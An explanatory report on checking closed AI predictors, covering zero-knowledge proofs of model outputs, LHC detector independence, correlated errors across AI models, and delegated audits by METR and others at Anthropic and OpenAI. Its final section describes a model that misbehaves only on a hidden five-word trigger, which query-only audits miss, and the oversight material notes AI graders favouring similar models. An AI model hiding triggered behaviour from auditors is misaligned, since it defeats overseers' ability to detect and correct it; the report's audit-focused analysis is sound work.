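A company that has found an attack on a common algorithm could prove this without revealing which algorithm it is. Cryptographers know how to prove that at least one statement on a list is true without revealing which, so the company could list five common algorithms and prove that it has an attack on at least one of them that takes fewer than a certain number of steps. This would show that the discovery is real, but it would also tell rivals which five algorithms to study.

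If an attack needs too much computation to run, the company would still need a way to verify how much it needs. It might test the attack on much smaller keys, but then readers would have to trust that the computation grows as expected for larger ones. Or it might write a formal proof of how much computation the attack needs and keep that proof secret. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presents a system that proves someone has a Lean proof of a public statement without revealing the Lean proof. But the system could handle only about 14% of the theorems tested from Lean's Mathlib library within four and a half minutes each, and many real attacks rest on assumptions that nobody has proved.

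Even a successful proof would probably have left the people who run computer systems unsure whether an attacker could read their messages next year. That depends on budgets, hardware and further improvements as well as the number of steps. Cleared experts could have examined the details in private and given an opinion on the risk, but the public would then have had to trust them.

### Proving which model gave an answer

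Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that an answer came from a particular model. Suppose the developer of a closed predictor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. When the predictor gives compound A a 70% chance of working in mice, the developer attaches a proof that the committed weights produce that answer when given that question. Outsiders learn nothing more about the weights, but they know the developer did not switch to another model or ask a human expert.

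The proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. If someone claims the answer is C, a checker can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes only three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, which also keep the matrices hidden.

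Producing the proof is the slow part. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved complete runs of language models with 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which was among the largest demonstrations at the time. Each proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took just under 15 minutes to produce. An ordinary run of such a model takes about a second, so producing the proof took hundreds of times as long.

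Proving all 200 answers in an audit would take about 50 hours, which an auditor could accept. But it would take too long for a company to prove every answer it gives its customers. The leading closed models are also almost certainly much larger, and if the time grew in proportion to size, one run of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours to prove. Newer systems may be faster, and several computers can share the work.

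Auditors could also ask for fewer proofs. The developer would commit to all 200 answers, and the auditors would then demand proofs for 40 chosen at random. If the developer had secretly used another model for 20 of the answers, the auditors would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. A signed statement from a secure chip takes much less computation than these proofs, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

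Whichever version the auditors choose, they have to check exactly what the proof covers. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a developer could run it 100 times and provide a proof for only the most convenient answer. The auditors can prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the developer has committed to the weights. The proof also has to cover any hidden instructions given to the model. If the predictor uses a search engine, the proof can show what the model did with the search results but not that the results were genuine.

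Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's calculations. The model in the proof may therefore differ slightly from the one customers use, so somebody should check that the two give nearly the same answers.

The 70% could be wrong even with all these precautions. A badly calibrated model, or one trained on the mouse results, can produce a valid proof for each of its answers. The auditors still have to wait for outcomes the model could not have had access to. With the proofs, they could at least count all 200 outcomes as evidence about a single model.

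## Why do physicists trust results from a collider no one else can build?

Physicists trust the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) mainly because two rival teams record its collisions with differently built detectors and keep their results from each other until they are ready to announce them. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together. No other collider like it exists, so no outside laboratory can repeat its most important experiments. Two detectors protect well against a fault in one, less well against bad luck, and hardly at all against a mistake that both teams make.

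### Two detectors on one ring

The detectors, ATLAS and CMS, sit at different points on the ring, and each has a team of more than 3,000 physicists. Each collision happens inside only one detector, so the teams never analyse the same collisions. CMS bends the paths of particles with one large 3.8-tesla magnet. ATLAS has a weaker central magnet of 2 tesla, surrounded by three huge ring-shaped magnets that let it measure muons (heavy relatives of the electron) a second time.

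CMS and ATLAS also detect photons differently. CMS uses 75,848 lead tungstate crystals, while ATLAS uses layers of lead and liquid argon. Delmastro (2017), in *Experimental Particle Physics*, rates the crystals better for measuring energy, but only the layers show how a particle's energy spreads with depth. A fault in the crystals would not affect the liquid argon. Junk and Lyons (2020) explain in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that physicists deliberately vary the designs because they think this is a better investment than building an exact duplicate.

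Each team usually keeps a result confidential until it releases a preliminary version. The teams even have separate statistics committees, partly because physicists fear that a rival would advise too much caution to make their result look less reliable. After the release, members of the rival team often referee the paper.

The teams also hide results from themselves. In a blind analysis, physicists settle their methods before they look at the data that matter, or have a computer offset the answer by a secret number until they have made every decision. Junk and Lyons describe a 1981 Stanford experiment that was not blind. It reported fractional electric charges on small metal balls, which suggested that quarks could exist on their own, but the experimenters had been looking at the charges while deciding which runs to accept. After Luis Alvarez, another physicist, suggested that the computer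 offset each charge by a random number until they had finished choosing runs, the experiment published no further results.

### The Higgs boson

In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson that theorists had predicted in the 1960s. Physicists express the strength of such evidence in sigmas, the number of standard deviations by which the data exceed what known processes would produce. They require 5 sigma for a discovery, and chance would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries.

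ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma and a mass of 126.0 GeV in *Observation of a New Particle* (2012). CMS reported 5.0 sigma and 125.3 GeV in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). (A proton's mass is about 1 GeV.) The masses differ by 0.7 GeV, slightly less than the combined uncertainty of about 0.85 GeV. The agreement on mass adds evidence beyond the two significances, because two unrelated faults would have been unlikely to produce a bump at the same mass. Both teams had also fixed their selection rules before looking at the new data.

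### What a second detector adds

Both teams had already seen hints of the particle in their 2011 data, at 2.9 sigma for ATLAS and 3.1 for CMS, or almost exactly 3 each. If there were no new particle, each team's result would be a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of two independent results like this has a standard deviation of √2, because their variances add. Two results of 3 sigma therefore combine to

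(3 + 3)/√2 ≈ 4.2 sigma.

Chance would produce a combined result that strong about once in 90,000 tries, compared with once in 740 for a single 3-sigma result.

The calculation is wrong if the teams share a source of error. If their errors have correlation ρ, the divisor becomes √(2 + 2ρ). When half of each team's variance comes from a shared source, ρ is 0.5 and the combined result falls to about 3.5 sigma. When all the variance is shared, ρ is 1 and the combined result is 3 sigma, so the second detector adds no significance.

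Physicists can allow for a shared error if they know about it, but an unknown one does more damage. Suppose both teams use a theory that predicts too few background events, and this adds 2 sigma to each result. That leaves only 1 sigma of each excess to explain, and the two correctly combine to 2/√2, or 1.4 sigma. Collecting more data would make the false signal look stronger.

### The 750 GeV excess

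Two working detectors can also show the same false signal by chance. In December 2015 both teams reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, as if a new particle six times as heavy as the Higgs boson had decayed into them. ATLAS put the excess at 3.9 sigma in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016). CMS put it at 3.4 sigma in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), using its 2012 data as well.

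The formula above would combine those figures to 5.2 sigma, which is enough for a discovery. But nobody had predicted a particle of that mass. The teams had searched a wide range of masses, and the wider the search, the more likely it is that a bump will appear somewhere by chance. Allowing for this reduced the significance to 2.1 sigma for ATLAS and 1.6 for CMS, which combine to only 2.6. That figure is somewhat too low, since it ignores that both bumps were in the same place. On the other hand, the ATLAS data fitted a broad bump better and the CMS data a narrow one.

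Theorists did not wait for confirmation before writing about the 750 GeV excess. In a talk called *The γγ resonance at 750 GeV* (Strumia, 2016), the physicist Alessandro Strumia counted 10 papers about it by 16 December, 101 by Christmas and 263 by 1 March. He called it "maybe the main discovery in 30 years" or "maybe the main statistical fluctuation". By August there were about 500, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016).

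That month the teams presented much more data. CMS had collected about four times as much as in 2015 and found no excess near 750 GeV (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016). The ATLAS excess had shrunk to 2 sigma, according to Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC*. Neither detector appears to have malfunctioned.

In his *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, Fowlie (2021) uses this episode to argue that physicists are too pleased with their record because, although they rarely announce a false discovery, every year they put a lot of work into some anomaly that later disappears. He has a point about the wasted effort, but the experimenters had claimed no discovery, and CMS wrote that it needed more data. Theorists used the result, but the field did not treat it as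 established, so they could drop it eight months later without correcting any textbooks.

### What the detectors share

ATLAS and CMS are less independent than their hardware suggests. They have at least four things in common:

- **The beam.** Both detectors record collisions from the same accelerator, and both teams calibrate the collision rate with the same kind of beam scan.
- **Simulation software.** Both teams use the program Geant to simulate how particles pass through a detector. In the 750 GeV search, both also used Pythia and Sherpa to simulate the collisions.
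- **Theoretical inputs.** Both teams need theorists' estimates of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, and of how often known processes occur.
- **Statistical methods.** The teams developed their methods for the Higgs search together.

Physicists reduce the danger by relying on data where they can. In the 750 GeV search, for example, CMS estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to the photon pairs it had recorded, and ATLAS did the same in one of its two analyses. Both teams also check their detectors against familiar particles such as the Z boson, whose mass earlier colliders measured very precisely.

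Different equipment does not help if everyone has the same bad habits. In 2003 four experiments reported a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, at 4 to 5 sigma. Six more supported it over the next couple of years, and some of the physicists won national prizes. Then larger studies found nothing, including one that repeated an original experiment with the same reaction and beam energy. Junk and Lyons suggest that the early teams had estimated backgrounds poorly and chosen their events without blinding, and that some had been unlucky. (In 2015 another LHC experiment, LHCb, did find pentaquarks, but they were much heavier and had a different composition.)

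### The W boson conflict

A second experiment can reveal an error without showing who made it. The W boson carries the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The standard model, physicists' main theory of particles, predicts its mass from other measured quantities as 80,353 ± 6 MeV. In 2022 the team behind CDF, a detector at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, published a measurement of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. That is about 7 standard deviations above the prediction. If the measurement is right, the standard model is missing something.

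CMS reported a W boson mass of 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, in agreement with the theory, in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024). If their errors are independent, CDF and CMS disagree by about 5.4 sigma, far too much to be due to chance. "We can't both be right," the CDF physicist Ashutosh Kotwal told Duke Today (2025). He has been searching both analyses for a hidden flaw.

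Shared theory was an obvious possible source of error. A W boson can decay into a muon and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes undetected, so physicists infer the W boson's mass by comparing the muons with a theoretical prediction. Until CMS had settled its methods, it hid its result by adding a secret offset of up to 500 MeV in either direction, so that nobody could steer the result towards the standard model. To test its approach, it also measured the Z boson's mass while ignoring one of the two muons from each decay, as if that muon were a neutrino, and got the correct mass.

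*Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (Amoroso, Andari and colleagues, 2023) compared the measurements made before CMS's within a common theoretical framework. The chance of the results disagreeing as much as they did was 0.5% with CDF included and 91% without it. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) argues that the theory is unlikely to explain the conflict, because physicists have studied the same modelling for all the experiments and the others agree with each other. One of those others, D0, used the same collider as CDF, so the collider is also unlikely to be the cause.

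The evidence points to a problem at CDF, but nobody has found one. CDF's spokesperson, David Toback, told CERN Courier that the team had no explanation and still considered the LHC measurements "early days". The Tevatron shut down in 2011, so CDF cannot collect more data the way ATLAS and CMS did in 2016. *Status of the W boson mass* concludes that physicists may need new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data.

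*Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes a way to make such disputes easier to settle. The LHCb team first measured how often W bosons produce muons of each momentum, without assuming the distribution that theory predicts. It then derived the W boson's mass in a separate step, which physicists can redo whenever the theory improves. The team demonstrated the method on only two weeks of data.

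### Secret test signals and open data

LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, tested its own scientists with fake signals. In September 2010 a few people secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the wave from two merging objects. Their colleagues knew that such tests might happen, but not when. They spent about six months analysing the signal and drafted a paper before the organisers revealed in March 2011 that it was fake. The test showed that the whole process, including the people, could find a signal of that kind, but not whether they would recognise one that nobody had thought to imitate.

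Auditors could do something similar with a closed model that analyses data. They could plant a false effect in some datasets, leave others alone, and see which effects the developer reports. This would not work for a model that predicts future events, because auditors cannot plant an outcome.

CERN also releases data that outsiders can use to check results. Under a policy it adopted in December 2020, the main LHC experiments start to release research-quality data about five years after collecting it, and aim to release the full dataset by the time an experiment closes. The delay gives the teams time to publish first, but it also prevents outsiders from using the data to check a new discovery when it is announced.

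Even with the data, an outsider can easily make mistakes. ATLAS has about 100 million readout channels, some of which may not be working at any given time, and Junk and Lyons warn that people outside the team may forget a calibration, a mistake that an internal reviewer would have caught. Fowlie worries that outsiders will use machine learning to search the data until something looks significant. He suggests that they could register their planned analyses as a condition of access. The same condition would suit an AI developer that lets outsiders study its model.

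### Could two AI predictors be as independent?

Suppose two predictors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree. If half of each predictor's errors come from questions that mislead both, the figure is only about 94%. How much weight their agreement deserves therefore depends on how separately their developers built them.

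The training data would be the hardest part to keep separate. ATLAS and CMS each record their own collisions, but two predictors trained on the scientific literature are trained on the same papers, including the wrong ones. In 2005, those papers would have included reports of about ten experiments that supported the false pentaquark claim. Two drug companies could each train a predictor on their own laboratory measurements, which would help with questions about drugs. Developers of general predictors could at least disclose which sources their training data have in common.

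The two models should also differ in design. A rebuild such as OpenFold3 may inherit the weaknesses of AlphaFold 3's method, and agreement between MicroDuet and the ECMWF model it corrects is weak confirmation. A better pair would be a physics simulation and a model that learned only from past observations.

The teams would have to work independently and not train their predictors on each other's answers. Both could commit cryptographically to their forecasts before comparing them, which would serve the same purpose as the confidentiality between ATLAS and CMS. Outsiders would still need some evidence that the developers had worked independently. They had no such evidence when two AI companies reported cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026.

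Incentives may matter just as much. ATLAS and CMS race each other to discoveries, but a false one would damage trust in everything else the team publishes. Experimenters also almost never test theories they invented themselves. By contrast, two companies that sell drug predictions both gain if customers believe AI can predict which drugs will work, so both may lean towards optimism. A customer could counter this by paying each company for the errors it finds in the other's forecasts.

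Physicists have an advantage over users of two closed AI predictors, because thousands of people from many universities work inside ATLAS and CMS. They can examine the detector, the software and the data, question a result before publication, and take their names off the paper if the answers don't satisfy them. If two experiments disagree, as CDF and CMS do, physicists can look for the cause, whereas outsiders who see two closed predictors disagree can conclude only that at least one is wrong. The predictors' developers can look inside, but they may not be able to trace a bad forecast to a particular fault, as an engineer can trace a bad measurement to a broken crystal in a detector.

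Detectors also produce new evidence about the world, whereas predictors mostly reinterpret existing evidence. The 750 GeV excess disappeared when ATLAS and CMS recorded more collisions. If two predictors both indicate that a drug will prevent dementia, querying them a thousand more times will not reveal a shared mistake, and somebody will still have to run the trial.

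## What happens when a whole field relies on one predictor?

If a hundred papers rest on the same predictor, its mistakes can appear in all of them, and together the papers may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Sharing a predictor may still be better for a field, because one very accurate tool can cause fewer errors in total than many less accurate ones. But scientists will find it harder to notice the errors that remain, especially once predictions have entered databases and the training data of later models.

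### Why a hundred papers can count as three

Suppose a hundred laboratories each estimate what share of a family of compounds damages the liver, and each estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average of the hundred estimates is typically off by only 1 point. But if the laboratories all use the same predictor and it underestimates liver damage, part of the error is the same in every estimate, and averaging cannot remove that part.

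Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two papers, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each result has variance σ², the average of n results has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

because each paper's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others. The average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent results:

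m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With n = 100 and r = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The average estimate of liver damage is then typically off by 5.5 points instead of 1.

| Correlation between errors | 10 papers | 100 papers | 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so beyond a certain point more papers of the same kind add almost nothing.

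The value of r depends on what evidence each paper has besides the predictor's output. It is close to 1 if the papers only report that output, and much lower if each laboratory also tests the compounds on liver cells. The formula applies only to papers that address the same question. If a hundred papers use the predictor on a hundred different proteins, nobody averages the results, but many may be wrong in the same way.

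### How often AI models make the same mistake

A field that uses several AI models may have less variety than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one of them, HELM, 71 language models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

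Two of the HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. When both were wrong, comparing their answers would almost never have revealed the error.

Two models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards and allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each option. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But this correction can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation, because the method treated any question that all of them failed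 as a hard question. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models. They could not determine whether the agreement on HELM came from the questions or from real similarity between the models. A scientist who wants a second opinion doesn't need to know, because agreement on a wrong answer is misleading in either case.

Taking a majority vote among several models does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Part of the gap may also be due to weaker models outvoting the best one.

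In forecasting, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. By the formula above, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 questions about world events. At face value, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably exaggerates how much they have in common, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always said 50%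 would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. A clearer sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro found no evidence that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when scientists use one AI model to check another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine models then graded the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67%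 of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which Kim and colleagues also found. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, current models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are more similar.

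Predictors of molecular structure also fail together. *A curated benchmark for cofolding models on kinase conformational states* (Sun and Head-Gordon, 2026) tested four of them on 1,420 cases involving kinases, proteins that switch between active and inactive shapes. Some drugs work by holding a kinase in its inactive shape, so chemists need to know which shape a drug produces. In 152 cases, none of the four models predicted the right shape in 20 attempts. If each model failed half the time, independently of the others, all four would fail in only about 89 cases. Some kinases may be hard to predict, but the models also shared a specific error: when a drug changes a kinase's shape, all four often predicted the shape the protein has without the drug. Sun and Head-Gordon suggest that the models default to the shapes most common in their training data.

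*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) used 2,600 test cases to show that three models designed like AlphaFold 3 share its weakness on unfamiliar molecules. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that the open model Boltz-2 is about as weak as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how mutations change a protein's shape. So another model of this type is probably least useful for checking predictions about unfamiliar molecules, which are the ones chemists most need to check.

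### When agreement is a good sign

Models may also agree because they are right. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how 59 models internally represent molecules, materials and proteins. Better models had more similar representations, as expected if they were learning the same physics. But on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information.

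Agreement between repeated predictions can also help chemists decide which ones to trust. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, looked at seven models that had each predicted 25 structures for every pair of a protein and a small molecule. A model's top prediction was right 96% of the time when its 25 structures agreed most closely, but only 6% of the time when they agreed least. Close agreement suggests that the model handles that case well, though the 25 structures don't count as 25 separate pieces of evidence. Broster and colleagues warn that a model can also predict the same wrong structure repeatedly, as happened with some of the kinases.

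### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

A predictor may also influence which questions scientists ask. The largest study of AI and research topics, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI. They used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics are close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured how widely each sample was spread across this space.

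The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that scientists were focusing on the same popular results without building on each other's work. A topic's popularity and funding explained little about where scientists used AI. They used it more where data were plentiful, which may leave out questions such as how natural phenomena began. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, so an individual scientist has little reason to avoid it.

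This is only weak evidence about shared predictors. The difference in breadth is small, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. They also note that some overlap helps scientists replicate and extend each other's results. The most common methods in their AI papers included older techniques such as support vector machines, which scientists typically train for a single project. One predictor that everyone uses could narrow a field more, if scientists avoid questions where its predictions are poor. It could also broaden the field by making little-studied proteins easier to work on.

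### How an error spreads

Suppose 50 of 1,000 compounds kill a bacterium. A predictor recommends 100 of the 1,000, and laboratories test those and find that 30 work and 70 fail. But they have no reason to test the 900 that the predictor rejected, so nobody finds the 20 good compounds among them. If a database then lists all 900 as inactive, a later model trained on it will learn to reject the same 20. Its agreement with the first predictor will look like confirmation, although nobody has tested those compounds.

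Training on predictions, even accurate ones, can make later models worse. The AlphaFold database contains millions of predicted protein structures, and AlphaFold 3's own training data reportedly included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained four models to predict a protein's sequence from its structure. They trained each model once on experimental structures and once on AlphaFold's predictions for the same proteins, then tested both versions on experimental structures. The two training sets differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average, far less than the width of an atom. Yet the models trained on experimental structures recovered 34% to 44% of the sequence, while those trained on predictions recovered only 17% to 28%.

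AlphaFold's structures are slightly too regular, and the models had apparently learned to rely on that regularity. The model that did best with experimental data dropped the most, from 44% to 17%. Scientists checking the predicted structures one at a time would have had little reason to worry.

### Why a shared tool may still be better

When scientists ask different questions, each needs an accurate answer more than an independent one. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared AlphaFold 3 and two similar models with an older docking program, which fits a molecule into a known protein structure. Of 489 molecules that bind to one enzyme, AlphaFold 3 misplaced 40 and the docking program misplaced 97. A chemist studying one molecule would do better with AlphaFold 3, even if every other chemist used it too.

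The tool that is best for each scientist is not always best for all of them together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan on decision-makers who share a scoring rule, such as employers ranking applicants. Even when the rule looks best to each of them, they can do worse as a group than they would with less accurate but independent judgements, because with a shared rule they all fail on the same cases.

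Shared errors are also easier to correct once found. Tan and colleagues trained a program to repair distorted protein structures and applied it to AlphaFold's predictions, and models trained on the repaired structures did significantly better. One correction improved a whole dataset, whereas different faults from a hundred laboratories would each have needed their own. If the predictor is closed, though, users depend on the developer to fix the error and say which versions had it.

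### Three remedies

A field can add a second, separately built model. At r = 0.3, another hundred papers based on the first predictor would leave the effective number at 3.3. If half of the original hundred had used a second predictor whose errors were unrelated to the first one's, the effective number would have been 6.4. If the errors in the two halves had a correlation of 0.15, it would still have been 4.3.

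The second model has to differ from the first in design, as the detectors at the LHC do, so a rebuild of the first would add little. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* tested several models of AlphaFold 3's type on protein complexes unlike those in their training data, and all did much worse than on a standard test set. HADDOCK, a docking program, ranked a high-quality prediction first in 73.7% of cases. The test favoured HADDOCK somewhat because it removed the difficulty of proteins changing shape when they bind. Still, a program like this is a better check on AlphaFold 3 than another model of the same type.

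Randomly chosen experiments can reveal errors that every model shares. In the example of the 1,000 compounds, a laboratory could test 90 of the 900 rejects at random. It would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one good compound. On average it would find two, which would suggest that the predictor had missed about 20. But those 90 tests would produce far fewer useful compounds than tests of the 100 recommended ones, and the whole field would benefit from knowing the error rate. A company is unlikely to pay for the random tests on its own, so research funders would probably have to.

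The easiest remedy is to label predicted data. A database should record whether each entry is a measurement or a prediction, and which version of which model produced each prediction. Tan and colleagues could compare measured and predicted structures because separate databases hold them. Labels let scientists find and remove the affected entries after someone discovers an error, though they cannot show that a prediction is wrong. The labels have to stay with the data when people copy it. If a paper reprints a predicted value without its label, the next database may record it as a measurement.

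## Can a few trusted examiners check a closed model for everyone else?

A few trusted examiners can answer questions about a closed model that nobody could settle from its outputs, but everyone else then has to rely on their judgement. For example, outsiders cannot tell whether the training data for Isomorphic's IsoDDE included the second binding site on cereblon that the model reportedly predicted. An examiner with access to the training records could search them for the site and publish a yes-or-no answer without Isomorphic having to release any data.

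AI companies have developed this kind of delegated checking furthest in safety research, so most of the evidence about how it works comes from that field.

### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team of six almost the same access as its own employees. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but could still require narrow redactions.

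The older terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review's publication and redact any part of it. The review was published five days later, but METR had agreed to it before the announcement. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

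In a much larger investigation, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

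Readers cannot see most of the grounds for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

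The main public evidence is a single index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative versions of the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. Sceptics can therefore dispute the published analysis, but they cannot dispute the evidence METR found more convincing, because it is not public.

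METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report that no outsider could have discovered by querying Claude. In August, the public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

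### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Four assessors are less likely than one to overlook a problem if their scopes overlap. If each examines a different part of the company, no part has more than one examiner, and some may have none. Delaying a finding is usually less harmful than redacting it, because readers eventually see the evidence. But a delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model that OpenAI was about to release.

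Anthropic also influences what its examiners check. Halfway through METR's investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports no reason. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know that nobody has checked the split.

### What query-only audits miss

Examiners who could only send questions to a model would learn far less than those with white-box access, who can also inspect its internals, because, as Casper and colleagues argued, they cannot try every input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so an examiner is very unlikely to find the right one by guessing. An examiner with white-box access can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and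 use this to choose which inputs to try next.

Access to the weights also lets auditors train the model a little more, which can bring back abilities that the developer's training suppressed without removing. It gives them some way to check the model's explanations of its own answers, which can sound convincing but be wrong. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation and the company's internal test results.

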